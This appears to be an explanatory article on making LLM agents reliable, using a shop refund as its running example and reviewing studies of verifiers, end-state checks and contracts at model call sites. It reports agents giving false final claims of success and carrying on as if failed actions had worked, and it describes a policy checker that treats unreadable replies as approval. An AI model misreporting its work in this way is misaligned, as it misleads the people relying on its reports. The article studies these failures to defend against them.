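Wang tested the two remedies separately. In each comparison, the task, model and fault stayed the same, and only the tool's interface changed. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

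In one test, the tool carried out the action but its response was lost. Interfaces that identified each intended effect and made retries safe reduced duplicates by 56.9 percentage points over 72 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). In another test, a record or the agent's permissions changed before the agent acted. Stronger protections, such as conditional writes, reduced unsafe changes by 50.0 percentage points. Wang repeated both tests with a persistent database and found nine duplicates and three unsafe changes with the weaker interfaces, but none with the stronger ones.

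The verification test used misleading tool results. The tool could report success when the task wasn't done, or failure when it was. With verification, the agent received evidence of the actual state, and without it, the agent had no access to that evidence. Over 144 matched pairs, verification reduced false final claims by 27.8 points, but the benefit differed greatly between models:

| Model | Reduction in false final claims |
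|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it. But it worded its final reports so cautiously that it avoided these false claims even without verification, so the verifier had none to prevent. The verifier may still be useful, because a report like "I could not confirm the refund" is honest, but the shop still wouldn't know whether to pay the customer.

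Wang caused the faults deliberately, so these figures measure how much the interfaces help after a fault, not how often such faults occur. The evidence in the verification test was also correct by design, whereas a provider's list can be out of date. Wang acknowledges that the effects might differ for real payment systems. The differences between models are tentative because their comparison included only eight groups of tasks.

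### Comparing the whole final state

An effect verifier that searches for a request key can confirm a refund, but it won't detect that the tool also cancelled the customer's voucher. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a simulated environment that also checks for unwanted changes. Its 507 tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

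Like *Agent-Diff*, Thinkingbox compares the records after each run with the expected result. Its developers prepared this target state in advance. The run fails if a change is wrong or missing, or if there is an extra one, such as a duplicate support ticket or a change to an unrelated record. The agent may take any route to the target. For order 1182, the target would contain one new €40 refund and one new email, with everything else unchanged.

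Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. These gaps are a good reason to keep the verifier on for every refund.

The failures also show why a successful tool call isn't enough. On average across the models, in 10.3% of failed runs, a call that changed the records succeeded but left them in the wrong state. For o3-pro, the share was 27.8%. In 79.9% of failed runs on average, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. In some of these, it carried on as if the action had worked.

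For 477 of the 507 tasks, Thinkingbox doesn't check the agent's final message, so an agent could refund €40, tell the customer in that message that she would receive €400, and still pass.

The method would also be hard to copy in a live shop. Somebody has to know the correct final state in advance, and Thinkingbox excludes tasks with several acceptable outcomes. Its databases contain only 72 to 231 rows, and each run has its own isolated copy. A shop could create these conditions in a test copy of its system, but in live use it would again have to limit the comparison to records that nobody else should be changing.

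## Judging whether the contracts are good enough

The refund plan now has clauses before and after each step, and a verifier that reads the payment provider's list. Someone at the shop still has to decide whether these checks are good enough for real money. The number of checks doesn't settle this, because a step with both a precondition and a postcondition can still pay the customer twice, as the contract that accepted a total of €110 allowed.

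Reading the program isn't enough to judge its contracts, because nothing in the code shows that a check is missing. A reviewer also needs a separate statement of what each step should guarantee. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to write such statements and applies it to 40 popular open-source agent systems.

They examined 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The refund system might call a model at one site to write the plan and at another to choose the next tool. The model's code doesn't guarantee a suitable reply, so the surrounding program must ensure one. These contracts cover a model's reply rather than a tool's effect, but a reviewer can use the same method for both.

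### Deriving the contract without seeing the code

Weng and colleagues divided the work among four language-model agents, each of which saw only what it needed:

1. The first agent reads the code and describes the job: what goes in, what should come out, what the output is for, and which variations are legitimate. It may not copy the existing checks. Every sentence must stay true if someone replaced the current prompts, formats and checks.
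2. Another agent sees only this description. It lists the ways the job could fail and proposes clauses to prevent them. The result is the expected contract.
3. A separate agent sees only the code and lists every constraint that the program enforces, with the line numbers. This is the implemented contract.
4. The last agent compares the two.

The separation matters because people who read the code first tend to overlook whatever it omits. A reviewer who sees that the refund tool compares the amount with the price may accept that check as the whole requirement and forget about earlier refunds.

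The description for step 2 of the refund plan might be: "Pay the customer the €40 that the shop still owes her for order 1182, once, without returning more than she paid. Employees may make other refunds on the order at any time." The description doesn't mention request keys, because a key is only one way to prevent a second payment.

A proposed clause enters the expected contract only if it passes three tests. Someone must be able to give a counterexample, a failure that could really happen without the clause. The clause must not reject any legitimate behaviour, and the other clauses must not already imply it. For the refund, the results might look like this:

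| Proposed clause | What could go wrong without it | Legitimate behaviour it rejects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| This request leads to exactly one payment | The answer gets lost and the executor pays again | None | Admit |
| The payment is €40, on order 1182 | The executor pays €45, or pays on order 1128 | None | Admit |
| Total refunds stay at or below €120 | An employee refunds €60 just before the step | None | Admit |
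| The total is €70 afterwards | The executor pays the wrong amount | An employee's €10 refund for late delivery | Reject |
| The provider answers within ten seconds | Nothing that harms the customer or the shop | A slow but correct refund | Reject |
| The amount is above zero | The executor "refunds" €0 | None | Reject, because the €40 clause implies it |

The second agent also assigns each clause to the earliest point where a check can decide it. For example, the program can check before the payment whether the order belongs to this customer, and checking afterwards would be too late.

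In the comparison, each expected clause gets one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The program enforces the clause at the right point, strongly enough and on every path | Every refund call passes through a gate that tests the limit |
| Partial | The check covers only some values, conditions or paths | The gate tests first attempts but not retries |
| Misplaced | The check comes too late or is too weak | The program compares the order with the customer only after paying |
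| Missing | Nothing in the program corresponds to the clause | Nobody looks for a second payment |
| Conflicting | The program allows what the clause forbids | The executor treats every timeout as a failure and pays again |

The method misses dangers that come from the implementation itself. If the refund tool also cancels the customer's vouchers, nobody could guess that from a description of the job. After deriving the contract, the reviewer should therefore ask someone who knows the tools what else they do.

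### Three strengths of enforcement

Weng and colleagues also recorded how strongly a program enforces each clause. Suppose the executor may make refunds only on order 1182. The shop could enforce this in three ways:

- **Asked for in the prompt:** The executor's instructions mention the rule. The model may still make a mistake, or follow a contrary instruction hidden in the customer's complaint.
- **Checked in code:** A gate compares the order number in every refund call with 1182 and rejects any other. This fails only if the gate has a bug.
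- **Impossible by construction:** The executor's login works only for order 1182, so it can't make a refund on any other order.

They assume that the last kind never fails. That's true only if someone has set up the login correctly, but inspecting one login is easier than predicting everything a model might write.

The 40 systems contained 5,017 constraints. Code checked 70.5% of them, and another 7.6% were impossible to violate. The remaining 22% appeared only in a prompt. In the ContrAgent tests, rules in the prompt gave far less protection than rules in code when the model was weak.

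Code can't test some instructions, such as a request to reason carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints concerned form, which code can always check. For example, TradingAgents, a system for financial analysis, asks its model for at most eight indicators with exact names. The program checks only that the reply contains a tool call, although it could easily count the indicators.

The systems also made little use of the strongest kind of enforcement. Of the clauses that should have been impossible to violate under the expected contract, only 25% were. 40% had a code check, and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt.

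### Many checks, few complete contracts

Code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites. But 63% of the 2,699 expected clauses weren't fully satisfied, and only 26 of 492 sites (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract.

An audit that only counted checks would miss the flaw in one used by STORM, a system that writes long articles. STORM asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The program then tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so it would treat a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer as approval.

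The 5.3% figure is a strict measure, because a site fails if it misses even one clause. Even if programs met 90% of expected clauses and the misses were independent, only 59% of sites with five clauses would satisfy all of them. The median is more informative, and it shows that half of the sites satisfied no more than about a third of their contract.

Most of the gaps were partial. For 39% of all expected clauses, the program checked the right property, but not for every value, condition or path. Another 15% were missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced. Clauses about the reply had the highest gap rate, 72%, even though nearly all the existing constraints on replies were code checks. Programs often checked whether they could read the reply, but not whether its content was acceptable.

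Almost half of the model outputs decided what the program did next or ran as code, and no person saw 73% of those. The gap rate at these call sites was 61%, only slightly below the 66% at the others, which suggests that developers took little extra care with them.

### Recurring gaps

Ten patterns covered 1,685 of the 1,697 gaps. The examples in the table apply them to the refund system:

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
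|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | The program asks for a plan although the complaint has no order number |
| Too much authority | 90 | The model that writes the email can also make refunds |
| Incomplete prompt | 242 | Nobody tells the planner that the customer has already received €30 |
| Badly assembled request | 93 | The program mixes the customer's complaint with the shop's instructions |
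| Partial format check | 249 | The program finds a refund call in the reply but doesn't check that it includes an amount |
| Unchecked content | 253 | The email says €400 and the program sends it |
| Failure treated as approval | 146 | A policy check returns an unreadable answer and the refund goes ahead |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The model chooses a tool that the program didn't offer, and the program runs it |
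| Check only in the prompt | 43 | The program asks for an amount within the limit and trusts the answer |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | The gate tests the limit on first attempts but not on retries |

Treating a failure as approval is especially dangerous because it can disable other safeguards. Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google, has an optional checker that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call follows the security policy. Weng and colleagues found that the checker allowed the call if the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model failed. Two later safeguards would have blocked the call after an error, but the checker had already turned the error into an approval. An effect verifier that reported "unknown" as "true" would have the same flaw.

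Weng and colleagues examined which gaps could cause a security problem and tested some of them on running systems. In most cases, a later check stopped the bad value or nothing acted on it. A minority caused real failures, and small code changes that enforced the missing clause stopped the original failure each time. They excluded gaps that led only to a crash or a poorer result, but a shop would care about some of those, such as a gap that causes an email to state the wrong amount.

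### How people checked the models' work

GPT-5.6 Sol powered all four agents, so the same model wrote the expected contracts and judged whether the programs met them. Two of the researchers independently checked each item, and a third settled their 604 disagreements. They made 17,428 judgments across all the automated stages, including tracing where each output went. They checked every expected clause and every verdict, but only a sample of the constraints extracted from the code. The reviewers of the expected contracts couldn't see the code.

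The reviewers' agreement was high by Gwet's AC1, the measure Weng and colleagues preferred, where 1 means perfect agreement. AC1 was 0.95 for the expected clauses and 0.92 for whether a description was free of implementation details. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, was only 0.60 and 0.33. Preferring AC1 was reasonable, because kappa can be low when reviewers accept almost everything, even if they seldom disagree. Still, the low kappa values suggest that the reviewers agreed much less about which few items were wrong.

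They flagged 48 descriptions as containing implementation details. Leaving these out changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point, so such leaks probably didn't affect the main result much.

It is harder to tell whether the model proposed the right clauses. Before the corrections, it had proposed 2,438 clauses for 537 jobs, about 4.5 each. The final dataset has 2,699 clauses for 579 jobs, about 4.7 each, so the reviewers seem to have barely changed the length of the typical contract. The model's lists may have been good, or it may be easier to approve a list than to notice what it lacks. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might accept slightly different clauses. Having a second team write its own contracts from the same descriptions would be a better test.

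The 63% figure is therefore less certain than the broader finding that many checks cover only part of what the program needs. The figure also comes from one version of each of 40 open-source systems, and commercial agents may be better or worse.

### What older studies of contracts can show

Researchers were studying contracts and assertions in ordinary software long before today's agents existed. An assertion is a true-or-false test that a programmer places in the code. The evidence from these studies that contracts improve software is weaker than one might expect for such an established method.

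In most of the 21 projects that Estler and colleagues examined in 2012, more than a third of routines and classes had a contract. That share stayed about the same over time, except during major redesigns. Preconditions tended to have more clauses than postconditions.

This measures how common contracts are but not whether they are good. *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (Ferreira, Mendes and Ferreira, 2024) reports in its literature review that most contracts in those 21 projects were null checks, which test only that a value exists. A refund step whose only clause said "there is an order number" would count as having a contract. Stability is also ambiguous, since a clause may stay unchanged because it is right or because everyone has forgotten it.

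The projects weren't typical either. Estler and colleagues required at least 5% of a project's elements to have contracts, and only six of the 44 Java projects they screened met their criteria. Several of the included projects were verification tools, and one was their own team's AutoTest. By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues examined 2,390 Android apps and found that most had no contracts. Apps with contracts kept using them in later versions, but the number of methods grew faster than the number of contracts.

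Ferreira and colleagues summarise three other studies that compared the number of assertions with the number of faults. In 2006, Kudrjavets and colleagues found that, in two Microsoft components, faults were less frequent where assertions were more frequent. Kochhar and Lo later found a similar link in 185 Apache projects on GitHub, especially where many developers were involved. Counsell and colleagues found no such link in two industrial Java systems.

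Correlations like these can't show that the assertions prevented the faults. Kochhar and Lo also found that developers who had more experience or owned more of the code used assertions more often. Such developers might have made fewer mistakes even without assertions.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who uses assertions. *Two controlled Experiments concerning the Usefulness of Assertions* (Müller, Typke and Hagner, 2002) reports two such experiments, with 22 computer science students in total.

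Müller and colleagues had nine students work on a C program, each doing one task with assertions and another without. Students extending existing code seemed to work faster with assertions, but the difference was significant only when time was measured relative to how long each student had spent on the training, not in minutes. Writing new code seemed to take slightly longer with assertions, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

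In the other experiment, 13 students had to rewrite a missing part of a Java library. Seven received code with assertions that the computer could test. The other six received the same conditions as comments in ordinary language. The first group tended to take longer, and its programs were slightly more reliable. The comparison measures the effect of making conditions testable, but doesn't show how either group would have done without any conditions.

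Müller and colleagues warn that both experiments had very little statistical power, so they would probably have missed a real difference. The students had also only recently learned to use assertions. The results are therefore weak evidence for a benefit, but not good evidence that there is none.

The EiffelBase comparison is the most relevant to the reviewer's question because it varied the strength of the contracts rather than whether programmers used them. None of these studies shows how many failures better contracts would prevent in an AI system's plans.

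### Testing what the user will actually use

A good clause is of little use if its check tests the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in many failed runs by coding agents. They tested 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects. A simulated user added requirements over time and reported faults, and the agent could correct its work up to twice at each stage.

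Of 732 runs, 263 ended in failure. In 198 of these (75.3%), the agent either didn't test the feature the way a user would reach it or tested a stand-in. For example, an agent might confirm that an internal routine for merging data works while the live service still uses the old behaviour. The equivalent for the refund would be testing the function that calculates the new total without checking whether the provider's list contains a payment.

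The figure doesn't mean that better tests would have prevented three-quarters of the failures. Feng and colleagues gave this label only to failed runs, and they knew how each run had ended. Agents may skip the user's path in successful runs too. And an agent that tested the right path might still have failed to repair the fault.

Their data also show why old checks should stay in use. Of 642 requirements that an agent had met and the researchers later retested, 73 (11.4%) failed. If someone changes the refund tool to handle vouchers, the shop should test the whole refund contract again, not just the new clause.

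Feng and colleagues took more care with their own tests. One author wrote the tests and another wrote the reference solution, in separate workspaces, so that the tests wouldn't copy the solution. Each test of a new feature had to fail on the previous version and pass on the new one. For selected tasks, they also checked whether valid alternative solutions passed and deliberately faulty ones failed.

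### A short review

A reviewer can combine these methods as follows:

1. Describe what the step must achieve, without naming the current tools or checks.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen the checks to derive the clauses. Require a counterexample for each clause, and remove any that reject legitimate behaviour.
3. Ask someone who knows the tools to add dangers that the description can't reveal, such as an automatic email or a delayed list.
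4. Settle the clauses before looking at test results. If the results lead to changes, as they did for Soteria's rules, test the new version on fresh cases.
5. Compare each clause with the program on every path, including retries, timeouts and manual corrections. An empty or unreadable answer must never count as approval.
6. Record how strongly the program enforces each clause. Start with the clauses that protect money or prevent irreversible mistakes, and move any rule that code can test out of the prompt.
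7. Run each check of an effect before the step, when it should not pass, and after a correct step, when it should. Observe the effect where the customer or an employee would find it.
8. Seed wrong effects in a test copy of the system and see which clauses fail. Include some harmless changes that shouldn't cause a violation.

For the last item, suppose the shop uses the contract with the request key, along with the limit on total refunds and the clause that protects the customer's other orders. The reviewer could try these changes in the test copy:

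| What the altered test copy does | What the checks find |
|---|---|
| Reports success without paying | No refund has the key, so the executor holds the email |
| Pays €4 | The amount is wrong |
| Pays €40 on order 1128 | The order number is wrong |
| Pays €40 twice with the same key | Two refunds have the key |
| Pays €40 twice with different keys | Nothing, because only one refund has the expected key and the total of €110 is below the limit |
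| Pays €40 and cancels the customer's voucher | Nothing, because no clause mentions vouchers |
| Pays €40 while an employee refunds €10 | Nothing, which is correct |

Two of the wrong effects pass the checks. To catch the double payment, the shop could require every new refund on the order to belong to a known request or a named employee. To catch the other, it could add the customer's vouchers to the records that the step must leave unchanged. The reviewer should then repeat all seven tests, because a badly written clause might also reject the employee's legitimate refund. The tests cover only mistakes that someone has thought of, so the shop should add every real failure to the table.
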